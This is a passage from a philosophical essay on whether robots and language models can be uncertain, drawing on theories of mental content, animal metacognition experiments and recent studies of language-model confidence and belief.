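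It can also be unclear what a state has the function of indicating. Dretske's example is a sea bacterium with internal magnets that guide it down into oxygen-free mud. If someone holds a bar magnet above it, it swims up and dies. This could mean that the magnets misrepresented where the oxygen is, or that they correctly indicated the local magnetic field. Dretske therefore requires that the creature be able to learn new ways of detecting the same thing. By this standard, if a robot could learn to raise its signal after a missed turn as well as on wet floors, the signal would indicate unreliable estimates rather than moisture. This is close to the test of source invariance, which Lippl and colleagues reached by quite different reasoning.

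### Millikan: what history selects

Ruth Millikan also explains content by history, but doesn't require learning. According to *In Defense of Proper Functions* (Millikan, 1989), an item has a particular "proper function" if it meets roughly one of two conditions. The first is that the item is a copy of earlier items that performed the function, and exists because they did. A heart has the function of pumping blood in this way, and keeps that function even if disease stops it from pumping. The second is that the item was made by something that has the function and normally performs it by making such items. For instance, the patterns on an octopus's skin get their function from the mechanism that produces camouflage. The definition covers words, customs, learned behaviour and artefacts as well as organs.

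On Millikan's theory, a representation means whatever had to be true on the past occasions when its use succeeded and helped keep the system in existence. A frog snaps at anything small, dark and moving, but snapping fed its ancestors only when the thing was food, so the frog's visual state means that food is there. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the state had to match the presence of food only often enough to be useful. Millikan's theory therefore avoids the problem with probabilities of 1.

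The part of the interval robot that holds or drops the parcel uses the range of distances. It does its job properly only if the robot is somewhere in that range, so even a hand-set range represents where the robot is, and is false if the robot is somewhere else. In the first robot, this function comes from the engineer's intention. Suppose the company then builds 10,000 more because the first few delivered their parcels correctly. The later robots have copies of the original bounds, and they have them because those bounds worked. The copies therefore meet the same condition as the heart, although no robot has learned anything.

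The sceptic can reply that managers chose the design deliberately, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy supports the point that an account of original content may appeal only to selection that doesn't depend on anyone's intentions. A hand-set margin can therefore have a real function and be really mistaken, but its content still comes from people. The signal that came to trigger laser readings through learning has a better claim to original content, because it was selected trip by trip according to costs.

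Millikan's theory still leaves a question about what that signal means. Paul Pietroski invented creatures called kimu, some of which have a brain state that occurs when they see red. These kimu enjoy seeing red, so they climb a hill every morning to look at the dawn, and this happens to keep them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at that hour. On Millikan's theory, the state means something like "fewer snorf this way", because it was useful only for avoiding snorf, even if no living kimu could recognize one. On Neander's theory, which covers only sensory states, it means red, because red is what the kimu's eyes respond to.

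The signal was useful to the robot because the robot's estimates were unreliable, so on Millikan's theory it represents unreliability. The robot's sensors respond to moisture and wear, so on Neander's theory the signal represents a wet floor or an old wheel, if we treat it as a sensory state. Both theories give the robot content of its own, but only on Millikan's is that content about uncertainty.

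Philosophers have begun to apply such theories to language models. Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière argue in *The Vector Grounding Problem* that training can select a model's internal states for how they relate to the world, especially when people reward the model for accurate answers. This again raises the question of intentions, because the people giving the rewards have intentions of their own.

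### Swampman, and robots with identical memories

If content depends on history, something without a history has no content. Davidson imagined Swampman, an atom-for-atom copy of Davidson that forms when particles happen to collide. Swampman talks about philosophy and goes to Davidson's house. On both Dretske's and Millikan's theories, however, he has no thoughts about anything, because nothing in him has been selected or has learned.

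Millikan accepts this result and compares such a double to fool's gold. It has all the marks by which people recognize purposes, but those marks don't give it a purpose, any more than turning litmus paper red makes something an acid. Dretske imagines a storm in a junkyard that produces a copy of an old Toyota Tercel, except that the needle of its "fuel gauge" doesn't move. Nobody designed the gauge to do anything, so it hasn't failed, even though we may want to call it broken.

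These replies are more convincing about gauges than about people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that if Swampman has the same sensation of red as Davidson, it presumably seems to him that he is seeing something red, and this seeming already has content. Dretske avoids this conclusion by denying that Swampman has any sensations.

Engineers can make identical robots with different histories. One robot can learn its settings over hundreds of trips, and an engineer can type exactly the same settings into another. The engineer can also copy the first robot's memory into a thousand new machines, which is common practice. All of these robots would behave alike, but the theories treat them differently.

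| | Typed in by an engineer | Learned by the robot | Copied from a robot that learned it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searle | No content for the robot | None, if learning is only running a program | None |
| Dennett | Derived | Derived, as in people | Derived, as in people |
| Dretske | The engineer's | The robot's own, if learning gave it control over behaviour | Not yet its own, until the copy learns for itself |
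| Millikan | A function from the engineer's intention | A function from the learning mechanism | A function inherited by copying |

On Dretske's theory, someone who wanted to know whether a robot was in doubt would have to check its history, because examining the robot wouldn't be enough. This is odd but not absurd. Dretske notes that a perfect copy of a $100 bill isn't money, because money has to come from the right source. But we care where a banknote came from because other people must agree to honour it, and nothing similar seems to depend on whether the parcel robot learned its caution or got it from a file.

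### Error that the robot can detect

The psychologist and philosopher Mark Bickhard bases an objection on this oddity. If a state is false because of its history, only someone who knows that history can tell that it is false, and a frog doesn't know what its ancestors ate. Yet animals learn from their mistakes, so they must be able to detect some errors themselves, and Bickhard makes this ability a condition of representation. On this account, an animal's state represents by anticipating what will happen if the animal does something. If the frog snaps and the expected result doesn't follow, the state was false, and the frog can respond.

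Suppose a faulty sensor on the interval robot's wheel counts one turn twice. The counter shows 100 turns when the wheel has made 99, so the robot has gone 62.20 m while its range is still [62.8, 63.0] m. The line is at 62.7 m. A robot with no other sensor reports "passed" and drops its parcel half a metre short. Its engineers will learn of the error from the customer, but the robot will never detect it and will rely on the counter just as much on its next trip.

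Another robot has a laser that measures its distance to a wall 100 m from the start. It predicts from its wheel range that the wall is between 37.0 and 37.2 m away. The laser reads 37.79 m, which puts the robot between 62.18 and 62.24 m from the start, outside its wheel range. The robot holds on to the parcel and checks whether a different number of wheel turns would explain the mismatch. With 99 turns, its wheel range would be 62.17 to 62.37 m, which fits the laser reading, while 98 turns would not fit. The robot corrects its count to 99, answers "not passed", and checks again after another ten turns.

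Bickhard distinguishes a range that is false only for an observer from one that is false for the robot itself. A thermostat also responds to a kind of error, the gap between the actual temperature and the set one, but it corrects the room's temperature, whereas the robot with the laser corrects its own estimate.

The robot has detected only that two numbers disagree. Both could be wrong, and they could be wrong even if they agreed. A person who reads two clocks is in the same position, and nobody can compare a belief directly with the facts. A fairer test is what the robot does about the disagreement. It could also have restored the overlap by widening its wheel range by 56 cm. A robot that always did this would keep its numbers consistent without trying to find out where it was.

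The robot could also have kept its count of 100 turns and decided that pi was about 3.11, since dividing the laser's range by 20 gives a value between 3.109 and 3.112. A robot willing to do this would be treating the number as a measure of how far its wheel travels per turn, not as pi. Such a measure should fall as the wheel wears down. For the number to stand for pi, the robot has to rule out 3.11, for example by using Archimedes' polygons, and look for the mistake in the counter, the laser, the wheel or the wall.

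John Haugeland makes this kind of refusal central to having thoughts about objects. One example in *Having Thought* (1998) is a chess player who sees a rook somewhere it could not legally have reached. The player will look again and ask whether someone has knocked the board. If impossible moves kept turning up, the player would have to conclude that this wasn't chess. In Haugeland's view, people can think about rooks or planets because they hold to standards about what such things can and can't do, and don't let violations pass.

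The robot with the laser and the polygons does some of this, but only because an engineer included the checks. If someone deleted them, the robot would go back to dropping parcels short. Haugeland complained that computers don't give a damn. Brian Cantwell Smith, a philosopher and computer scientist, develops the point in *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) by separating reckoning from judgment. Reckoning is the kind of calculation computers are good at, which for Smith includes machine learning. Judgment requires a commitment to the world itself, rather than to one's own picture of it, and taking responsibility for getting it right. By this standard, the laser improves the robot's reckoning but brings it no closer to judgment.

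Smith's standard seems too high as a condition for being unsure, though it is plausible for deciding whom to trust with a serious decision. A bored contestant in a pub quiz may have no idea whether the next digit of pi is a 5 or a 6, and not care. Haugeland could answer that even the bored contestant cares about getting plenty of other things right, while the robot doesn't care about anything. But that would make caring a condition for having a mind in general, and wouldn't show what it adds to this particular doubt. Unlike the robot without a laser, the contestant has some way of finding out that a guess was wrong.

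## Monitoring one's own uncertainty, and whether it must be felt

Being unsure, representing oneself as unsure and feeling unsure are different things, though in adults they often occur together. A quiz contestant who can't tell whether the next digit of pi is a 5 or a 6 is unsure about pi. The contestant may also think "I don't know this one", which is a thought about their own mind, and may have the nagging feeling of half-remembering a fact. A driver who slows down for a blind bend while chatting to a passenger may be unsure what is round it without thinking about their own doubt or feeling anything in particular.

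Rosa cites young children and animals as examples of thinkers that can be unsure without representing themselves as unsure. For example, an animal that can't tell whether a predator is in a cave only has to think about the cave. Psychologists have tried to find out by experiment whether animals in fact think only about the cave.

### Animals that decline a test

*The Cognitive Architecture of Uncertainty* (Smith, Jackson and Church, 2019) looks back on the first experiment to test whether an animal monitors its own uncertainty. A dolphin called Natua had to press one paddle for a tone of 2,100 Hz and another for any tone from 1,200 to 2,099 Hz. A third paddle let him skip the trial and go on to an easy one. He used it most at about 2,085 Hz, which is less than 1% below 2,100 Hz and near the limit of what he could distinguish. On hard trials he also swam slowly, waggled his head or worked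 his jaw. Observers who didn't know the pitch rated this hesitation, and their ratings rose and fell with pitch in the same way as his use of the third paddle.

Hampton, in *Multiple demonstrations of metacognition in nonhumans*, gives three explanations that don't involve Natua looking into his own mind. Tones just below 2,100 Hz had earned him few rewards, so he might have learned to avoid them. He might have learned to press the third paddle whenever he noticed himself hesitating. Or he might have pressed it by default because neither of the main paddles attracted him much. Smith and colleagues answer the first explanation by arguing that Natua could hardly have learned a habit for a tone he couldn't tell apart from its neighbours. That is a good reply, but it doesn't rule out the other two explanations.

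Rhesus monkeys did something similar with their memories. *Why Cognitive Psychologists Should Know Comparative Psychology* (Smith, 2003) describes an experiment in which monkeys saw four pictures for about a second each, then a fifth, and had to respond "there" or "not there" depending on whether the fifth had been among the four. They could also respond "uncertain" and avoid the long time-out that followed a mistake. Like people, monkeys tend to remember the beginning and end of a list best. When the fifth picture had been among the four, these monkeys declined more often if it came from the middle of the list than if it came first or last. They could not have relied on particular pictures as a cue, because the experimenters assigned 101 shapes to the positions at random. Hampton notes that both monkeys declined most often when the fifth picture was new. This made sense for one of them,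 which did rather badly on those trials, but it was odd for the other, Baker, which was usually right.

In *Rhesus monkeys know when they remember*, Hampton (2001) showed two monkeys a picture and, after a delay, let them choose whether to take a test in which they had to pick it out from several others. They had to choose before they saw the test. A correct answer earned a favourite food, and declining the test always earned a less attractive one. The monkeys had this choice on two thirds of the trials and had to take the test on the rest. They were more accurate on the tests they chose to take than on those they had to take.

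The monkeys chose whether to decline before the test appeared on the screen, so they couldn't have been reacting to their own hesitation over it, and they weren't choosing between declining and a particular answer. The pictures also changed every day. On some trials Hampton showed no picture at the start, so there was nothing to remember, and the monkeys declined nearly all of those tests. They also declined more often after longer waits. Hampton tentatively concludes that they were checking their memories, since the other explanations he considers fit badly.

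Kepecs, Uchida and colleagues (2008), in *Neural correlates, computation and behavioural impact of decision confidence*, looked for confidence in rats' brains. The rats sorted mixtures of two smells by which smell was stronger, a task that gets harder as the mixture approaches half and half. In the researchers' model, a rat takes a noisy reading of the mixture and chooses according to which side of the halfway point the reading falls on. The model defines the rat's confidence as the distance between the reading and that point.

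This model predicts that rats should be more confident about easy mixtures than hard ones when they are right, but less confident about easy mixtures when they are wrong. This is because a reading of an easy mixture that lands on the wrong side of the boundary usually lands close to it. Many single neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain above the eyes, fired in this pattern. A habit attached to particular smells would not explain it, because the same mixture went with high confidence on some trials and low confidence on others. When rewards were delayed, the rats also waited longer if the model predicted high confidence. Lak, Costa and colleagues, in *Orbitofrontal cortex is required for optimal waiting based on decision confidence*, later inactivated this region. The rats still sorted the smells as accurately as before, but their waiting no longer followed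 their confidence properly, which shows that the signal affected their behavior.

### Doubt about the world or about oneself

In *Comparative Metacognition*, Carruthers and Williams (2019) accept that monkeys make flexible decisions in such tasks but deny that the monkeys need to represent their own uncertainty to do so. They define metacognition as having to be about other mental processes, and a process can control another without being about it. Attention, for example, selects among perceptions without representing them as perceptions. In *Two Concepts of Metacognition*, Carruthers recommends that researchers study control and self-representation separately.

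On this account, a macaque choosing the longer of two nearly equal lines expects that either choice may well lead to a boring time-out, so it prefers the opt-out button. It needs only a weak expectation of success and a dislike of time-outs. Suppose a treat is worth 1 to the macaque, a time-out is worth −2, and opting out is worth 0. If its answer has a probability p of being right, answering is worth p − 2(1 − p), so it should answer only if p is more than 2/3.

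This account has made a successful prediction. Capuchin monkeys, unlike macaques, made little sensible use of the opt-out button in early studies, and some researchers inferred that they lacked metacognition. Carruthers and a colleague suggested in 2012 that capuchins might mind risk less. If a capuchin values a time-out at only −0.5, it should answer whenever its chance of being right is above 1/3, and with two options even a blind guess is right half the time. Capuchins began to opt out on hard trials when experimenters later gave them six options, which cut the success rate of guessing to less than 20%.

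Carruthers and Williams also cite an experiment in which Nicholson and colleagues gave adults an opt-out task modelled on the animal ones and another task that asked them to state their confidence. Performance on the two was almost uncorrelated, and autistic adults did as well as the others on the opt-out task but worse at stating their confidence. If opting out depended on knowing one's own mind, the results of the two tasks should have been more alike. This is moderately strong evidence that it doesn't, though a low correlation can also come from noisy measurements, and Carruthers and Williams admit that there could be two kinds of metacognition.

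Subias, Katsu and Yamada (2024), in *Metacognition in nonhuman primates*, report a consensus that great apes and some macaques can monitor some of their own cognitive processes. Their best evidence against a purely outward-looking account comes from monkeys with an impaired dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, a region involved in planning and control. In several studies, these monkeys' judgments about their memory or perception didn't match how well it was working, and they acted as if they didn't know things they did know. If a weak memory alone made monkeys opt out, monkeys with good memories should not have done so. Carruthers could answer that the impairment affected how the monkeys weighed risks.

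Hampton's trials without a picture are harder for Carruthers to explain. A monkey that has to decide before the test has nothing in front of it to judge, so its expectation of success must come from whether it finds anything in memory, whereas a monkey comparing two lines can base its expectation on the lines. By 2022 Carruthers and Williams still rejected most claims of animal metacognition, but they had come to accept that failed memory searches and curiosity both produce representations with the content "unknown". They also accepted that animals decide how much mental effort to make using a signal of how much of their mental capacity is in use. They call this metacognition model-free, because the animal represents something about its own mind without having any model of what a mind is.

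The remaining disagreement is partly about words, since both sides can say that the monkey responds to the lack of a memory. According to Subias and colleagues, the psychologist Josef Perner thinks the hardest problem in this research is distinguishing being in a state from knowing that one is in it.

### An opt-out button for the tolerance robot

Suppose engineers give the tolerance robot an opt-out button. The robot has to answer "passed" or "not passed" by comparing the line with its estimate of 62.8 m, but it presses the button instead if the line is within a fixed 0.1 m of that estimate.

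The robot would do well in Natua's experiment. It declines lines between 62.7 and 62.9 m and answers the rest. Its true position is 62.83 m, so it would make mistakes only on lines between 62.80 and 62.83 m, all of which it declines. It would also pass Hampton's comparison of chosen and forced tests. With lines spread evenly from 62.5 to 63.1 m, it would get 95% right when it has to answer every time and 100% right on the tests it chooses to take.

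It can even reproduce the pattern from the rats' brains, if its estimate varies from trip to trip. Suppose the estimates follow a normal distribution around the true position, with a standard deviation of 10 cm. An engineer who made the robot answer every time could record the gap between its estimate and the line:

| Distance from true position to line | Wrong answers | Average gap when right | Average gap when wrong |
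|---|---|---|---|
| 5 cm | 31% | 10.1 cm | 6.4 cm |
| 10 cm | 16% | 12.9 cm | 5.3 cm |
| 20 cm | 2% | 20.6 cm | 3.7 cm |

As the task gets easier, the gap grows when the robot is right and shrinks when it is wrong, as confidence does in the rats. The robot produces this pattern by subtracting one number from another. The rats' neurons are still good evidence of a confidence signal, but such a signal can be very simple.

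A fixed threshold doesn't by itself distinguish the robot from a monkey. Smith compared the monkey Baker's results with those of 226,981 simulated animals, each of which took 8,000 trials with fixed cut-offs for responding "there", "not there" or "uncertain", and used the cut-offs of the closest match to describe Baker's strategy. But those cut-offs applied to the strength of a memory, which depends on how well the animal has learned the picture, whereas the robot's threshold applies to the distance between its estimate and the line, regardless of how good the estimate is.

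The robot would therefore fail the equivalent of Hampton's trials without a picture, in which the monkeys declined the test. Suppose a technician switches off the turn counter, carries the robot to an unknown point on the track and asks whether it has passed the line at 62.9 m. The counter reads zero, so the robot calculates its position as 0 m, far outside its threshold, and answers "not passed" without pressing the button.

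A wet floor would work too. If the wheel slips by 0.4%, the robot is at 62.58 m, but its estimate remains 62.8 m. That estimate is 15 cm past a line at 62.65 m, so the robot answers "passed" when it hasn't reached the line. The experimenter has made the estimate less reliable without changing the gap between the estimate and the line, and the robot's use of the button doesn't change. An engineer could add a rule for wet floors, but, as with source invariance, the robot would fail again when it met a new cause of error.

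The extended interval robot does better because its range widens on a wet floor. If it starts each trip with the whole track as its range, it also withholds its answer when it has no turn count. But that range describes the robot's position on the track, so Carruthers would say it involves no metacognition.

To represent something about itself, the robot would need a different kind of record, one about its own estimates. Suppose it records that 12 of its last 200 ranges were wrong and widens its next range accordingly. Such a robot monitors its own reliability without any concept of a mind, much as Carruthers and Williams now allow for animals. This monitoring could be useful, but the interval robot didn't need it to leave a question open.

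### Feelings of knowing and not knowing

The philosopher Joëlle Proust describes another way to monitor one's own thinking without having thoughts about it. In an interview with the online magazine 3:AM, Proust discusses "noetic feelings", also called epistemic feelings, such as the sense that a face is familiar or the conviction that a name is on the tip of one's tongue. Proust argues that infants and most vertebrates can find something familiar without representing their own beliefs. Proust (2019) objects to defining metacognition as knowing what one knows, because this requires concepts of knowledge and of mental states, while animals seem to have a nonverbal kind of metacognition.

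Proust thinks these feelings come from cues in the mental activity itself, such as how easily an answer comes, rather than from inspecting what the activity is about. A reader commenting on Proust's post *How does metacognition work?* notes that Carruthers's theory agrees with Proust's on one point, that people have no direct access to their own thoughts. Cues can also mislead. According to Subias and colleagues, monkeys overestimate or underestimate their own performance when experimenters manipulate cues such as how similar the pictures are.

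*Feelings of (un)Certainty and Margins for Error* (Dokic, 2014) connects these feelings with Williamson's margins. Dokic argues that, in normal conditions, a feeling of certainty about what one sees tracks whether the judgment is safe, meaning that it could not easily have been wrong. Someone looking at the unmarked clock from a distance would feel sure that the hand is nearer to four than to nine, but unsure whether it points to 4:00 or 4:01. The feeling would keep their judgments within their five-minute margin even if they didn't know what that margin was.

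An engineer could give a robot a signal that does the same job. For example, a Kalman filter could track how far each laser reading differs from its prediction, and slow the robot down when large differences become common. Like Proust's cues, this signal would depend on how well the estimation is going and would affect what the robot does next. It is much less clear that the robot would feel it.

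Some people would refuse to call it metacognition for that reason. Comstock (2019) holds that metacognition is conscious by definition. Hampton more cautiously notes that introspection might not require consciousness, though the two are closely linked in people. Comstock's definition would settle little about robots, because we would have to find out whether a robot was conscious before deciding what to call its signal.

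### Can there be doubt without consciousness?

Searle argues in *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992) that every mental state must be conscious or able to become conscious. Someone fast asleep still has beliefs about pi, but they count as mental only because they could become conscious. On this view, if the interval robot can't be conscious of anything, its states can't be beliefs or doubts.

Searle starts from the fact that people always think of things in some particular way. Someone who knows no chemistry can want water without wanting H2O, even though the two are the same. He claims that facts about behaviour or brain cells can never fully determine which way a person is thinking of something. He holds that only a conscious thought can do that, so an unconscious state is a thought only if it could become a conscious one.

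The claim about behaviour and brain cells is the weak point. Someone who wants water but knows no chemistry will walk past a bottle labelled "H2O", but will drink from it after a chemistry lesson. Functional roles can therefore distinguish many ways of thinking. Robots can differ in this way too, since a robot that uses its 3.14 as pi will reject a correction to 3.11 that a robot using it to measure wheel travel would accept. Searle would answer that such differences can never be complete, and that somebody still has to interpret them. But conscious thoughts may be no more definite. People can be conscious of thinking about pi without having settled whether they mean a ratio, a number or a symbol.

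Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *AI Wellbeing*, note that most theories of belief and desire don't require conscious experience. They imagine meeting an advanced alien species. We could plausibly learn what the aliens believed and wanted while remaining unsure whether anything in their heads could produce consciousness. The same would apply to their doubts. If the aliens sent out a scout before landing, we could conclude, without knowing what being an alien feels like, that they were unsure whether landing was safe.

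Theories such as Schwitzgebel's are unusual in counting feelings among the marks of belief, but even under them, a being with the right behaviour and thoughts but no feelings would be a borderline case. The functionalist reply is strongest for credences. A credence of 0.8 in rain need not feel different from one of 0.7, yet the difference can change how much someone would pay for a bet. The reply is weaker for anguished doubt, like that of the mother who can't stop believing in her son's innocence, because the anguish is a large part of what we mean by such doubt.

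### Monitoring as an indicator of consciousness

Even if doubt doesn't require consciousness, a machine that monitors its own uncertainty might be more likely to be conscious. *Identifying indicators of consciousness in AI systems* (Butlin, Long and colleagues, 2025) draws a list of indicators from scientific theories of consciousness. Each indicator a system has is some evidence that it is conscious. One of them is metacognitive monitoring that distinguishes reliable perceptions from noise.

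This indicator comes from higher-order theories, which hold that a mental state is conscious because the mind represents that state in some way. The brain's visual areas are active when a person sees something, when they imagine it, and when neural activity fluctuates at random. The brain needs a way to tell these apart so that the person doesn't take an imagined tiger for a real one. According to one version of the theory, a perception becomes conscious when a monitoring process marks it as a reliable sign of how things are now.

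The robot with a laser does a crude version of this when it corrects a faulty turn count, but few people would conclude that it is conscious. Higher-order theories typically require more than monitoring. The same list also includes a general system that forms beliefs and chooses actions, taking the results of the monitoring into account.

The strength of the evidence also depends on how likely the theory behind it is to be true. Someone who gives this theory a probability of 20% can't get more than a 20% probability of consciousness from it, however well a robot meets its conditions. Other theories might add to that figure, but some philosophers hold that consciousness depends on being alive or on the physical make-up of a brain, and they would give a robot's monitoring little weight. Butlin, Long and colleagues proceed on the disputed assumption that the right kind of computation would be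 enough for consciousness. An engineer who had read their list could also build in a monitoring program just to meet it, and the program would then be poor evidence of consciousness.

If rats can compute confidence with a few simple operations, then either consciousness is widespread or confidence signals are common without it. The opt-out experiments can't show which is true, because they measure how animals act on their uncertainty and provide no independent evidence of whether the animals feel it.

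### Could it matter to the robot?

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that a system with beliefs and desires could have wellbeing even if it has no experiences. If so, the common view that we owe nothing to a machine that can't feel may be wrong. Their argument is about what they call language agents, programs that combine a language model with files of memories, goals and plans. In one simulated town, an agent with the goal of holding a Valentine's Day party invited the other residents and asked them what they would like to do there.

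Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that the agent may have wellbeing. On most theories of belief and desire, it believes things about its neighbours and wants to hold a party. On a leading theory of wellbeing, a life goes well to the extent that desires are fulfilled, and a desire can be fulfilled without anyone feeling anything. If something can be good for a being in this way, the being has wellbeing. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini don't consider the argument conclusive, but they think it is likely enough to be right to call for great caution.

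The main objection is that nothing can be good or bad for a being that has no experiences. On this view, a satisfied desire may be good for a person only because things can matter to that person. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini reply by imagining a being that behaves just like a human but has no experiences. They then give it a single permanent experience, an unchanging white visual field, and argue that it would be strange if this made all its satisfied desires start to be good for it. They add that a person's life can improve during dreamless sleep if something the person wants happens.

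The white field is a good argument against the idea that any experience will do. It works less well against the view that the experience must be connected with the desire, so that the being could at least be glad to get what it wanted. The sleeper fits that view, because he or she can wake up and be pleased. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini would reply that this brings in a special kind of desire just to save the objection. But the distinction between wanting something and merely being disposed to bring it about isn't new. They themselves discuss Chris Heathwood, who argues that only desires involving real attraction contribute to wellbeing. A person with a compulsion to turn on radios, for example, may get nothing out of turning them on.

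They place self-driving cars much further from adult humans than language agents are, because cars can represent and do less. The parcel robot would be even further away. It can perhaps be unsure whether it has crossed the line, but on a desire-based theory, doubt alone does not give it wellbeing. It would also have to want to deliver the parcel, and the $9 that its program assigns to dropping one short is a cost to the company rather than to the robot.

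## Language models and the robots they steer

Engineers set the margins of the tolerance, interval and probability robots by hand. Nobody does this for a language model, a program that learns from large amounts of text to predict how a text continues. If a chatbot replies that it is "fairly sure", whatever lies behind those words came from training, not from a line of code. Engineers have also begun to let language models choose what a robot does next, so a model's confidence can determine whether a robot arm moves.

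### Three ways to measure a model's confidence

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a text, it calculates the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. A program picks one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, describe three ways in which researchers use this process to assign a model a degree of confidence in a claim, such as the claim that David Fincher directed the film *Fight Club*.

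- Token probabilities: they ask whether Fincher directed it and look up the probability of "Yes" as the next token.
- Repeated sampling: they ask 100 times who directed it. If the answer is "David Fincher" 95 times, they put the confidence at 95%.
- Stated confidence: they ask how confident the model is and use the percentage in its reply.

Keeling and Street argue that researchers generally mean such figures literally, as descriptions of a model's degrees of belief, or credences. They think it is plausible that language models have credences, though the evidence was inconclusive. They also argue that even if models do have credences, the three methods may fail to measure them, so the published figures could be mostly false.

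Supporters of the literal reading point out that researchers often say they want an honest model. Some researchers also worry that a model could give well-calibrated percentages by only imitating a well-calibrated person. That worry makes sense only if they think a model's confidence is more than the percentages it prints.

A program picks the tokens at random, so the same question can produce "75%" once and "90%" the next time, and whether a stated confidence matches a credence is partly luck. Asking many times evens out the luck, but the results then depend on settings that the user chooses. One of these, the temperature, sharpens or flattens the probabilities. If "Yes" has a probability of 75% and "No" 25% at a temperature of 1, "Yes" rises to 90% at a temperature of 0.5 and falls to 63% at a temperature of 2, yet changing the temperature can hardly change what the model believes. Keeling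 and Street suggest a temperature of 1, the usual value in training, but add that nobody has explained why the frequency of an answer should reveal a credence.

A language model assigns probabilities to tokens, not to propositions as credences require. If the model is asked whether Fincher directed a film, "Yes", "sure" and "absolutely" all affirm that he did, so their probabilities should perhaps be added. But some probability also goes to irrelevant tokens such as "triangle", so the probabilities of the affirmative and negative answers don't add up to 1. Dividing by their total solves that problem but ignores "probably" and "unsure", which also express attitudes. It isn't clear how to combine a 70% probability of "Yes" with a 12% probability of "probably". Rewording the question also changes the figures.

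These are good reasons not to identify a credence with any one of the three numbers, but weaker reasons not to use the numbers as evidence. Bathroom scales whose readings vary slightly still measure weight, because the weight itself is stable. In 2024 there was little evidence of anything similarly stable behind a language model's numbers. Researchers could train probes on a model's internal activity to tell true statements from false ones better than chance. But Keeling and Street pointed out that this would also work if the model had desires that happened to be stronger for true statements. More direct tests have appeared since.

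### One number behind 16 answers

*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, September 2026) looked for a stable state behind models' many different answers, using 500 cases in each of three domains. The models judged from medical records whether each patient should be tested for chronic kidney disease. They also read transcripts of Werewolf, a game in which players try to work out which of them is secretly the werewolf, and predicted which of two groups in a social-science experiment would score higher.

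Each model answered 16 questions about every case. One asked for a probability, two asked for a rating on a five-step scale, and 13 asked for a decision, such as whether to vote a player out. Twelve of the decisions came with explicit stakes, worded in three ways that should not affect the decision. For example, an instruction to act if the probability is above one third is equivalent to a bet that wins 2 points if the event happens and loses 1 if it doesn't, and to a rule that missing a real case is twice as bad as a false alarm.

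Smolin and Wilder assumed that a single hidden number between 0 and 1 influenced all 16 answers to a case, with a higher number making "yes" more likely each time. They estimated this number from some of the answers and used it to predict the others. For the most capable models, the predictions put pairs of cases in the right order about 80 to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Allowing two hidden numbers instead of one brought no detectable improvement.

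The strongest model in the study was GPT-5.6 Terra, an OpenAI model from 2026. With every wording, it changed from "no" to "yes" close to the probability the instructions required. The answers of weaker models, such as Google's small Gemma 3 4B from 2025, followed the hidden number only loosely and varied with the wording. These models often acted only at a higher probability when the decision was described as a bet. Smolin and Wilder also fitted their statistics to two domains and two wordings, then predicted decisions in the third domain with the third wording. This worked well for strong models but much less well for weak ones.

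The stakes make this a demanding test. It resembles changing the penalty for dropping a parcel to see whether the probability robot adjusts, and Lippl and colleagues recommended such tests because the prediction can fail. The study also partly answers Keeling and Street's doubts about stated confidence. For the best models, the single stated probability predicted the other answers more than 90% as well as all the remaining answers combined.

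On an interpretationist view like Dennett's, which ties belief to successful prediction, these results are direct evidence that strong models have degrees of belief. The tolerance robot's behaviour fitted two descriptions equally well, but a rival description is much harder to fit to sixteen answers at different stakes.

Other views of belief require more than successful prediction. Keeling and Street take a credence to be a real state that helps cause behaviour, but Smolin and Wilder inferred their number statistically, without locating it in the model. Smolin and Wilder accept that a sceptic could grant all their results and still deny that the models believe anything. An engineer could program the probability robot to answer all 16 questions from its stored 50%, and that one number would then predict its answers perfectly. Dennett could reply that anyone who has read the robot's program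 can predict its answers without mentioning belief, whereas nobody has such a simple rule for GPT-5.6 Terra. Neither machine would persuade Searle, and Davidson would ask whether the model understands that it could be wrong.

It is also unclear what would have the belief. Smolin and Wilder had two models, DeepSeek V3.2 and Gemma 3 12B, reason about the same case several times and give several probability estimates after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the estimates came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. The same model can therefore give a player a high chance of being the werewolf in one conversation and a low chance in another running at the same time, whereas a person who changes their mind doesn't usually hold both opinions at once.

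### Does confidence affect what a model does?

A state that predicts answers might still have no effect on what a model does. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), Kumaran, Daw and colleagues tested whether a model's confidence affects whether it answers at all. Most of their results come from GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, but they also used Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek-V3 and a Qwen model with 80 billion parameters. The experiment had four phases.

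In phase 1, GPT-4o answered 1,000 factual questions, each with four options and no way to decline. It got 63.7% right. The researchers took the token probability of the chosen option as GPT-4o's confidence, after using a separate set of questions to correct for overconfidence.

In phase 2 they added a fifth option for declining and told the model that it was "better to be safe than sorry". GPT-4o declined 56.6% of the questions, and its accuracy on the rest rose to 69.1%. Its confidence in phase 1, when it couldn't decline, predicted which questions it would decline. Confidence had about ten times as much effect as the question's general difficulty, its subject matter or how easy it was to look up. GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or decline when its confidence was about 77%.

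In Phase 3, the researchers intervened on Gemma 3 27B, a model whose internal activity can be inspected. They compared its activity on high-confidence and low-confidence questions and took the average difference. They then added this difference to the model's activity, or subtracted it, while the model worked on 500 other questions. Gemma declined 28.2% of these questions without intervention, 66.5% when pushed towards low confidence and 7.0% when pushed towards high confidence.

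This is the language-model equivalent of editing the interval robot's stored range to see whether it still holds back its parcel, and it is much better evidence than a correlation. One weakness is that the researchers chose their high-confidence and low-confidence questions by comparing the probability of the best answer with the probability of declining, so the pattern they added may have contained a readiness to decline as well as a lack of confidence. They attribute 67% of the effect to a shift in confidence, but that shift includes the change in the probability of declining, which is very close to the decision itself.

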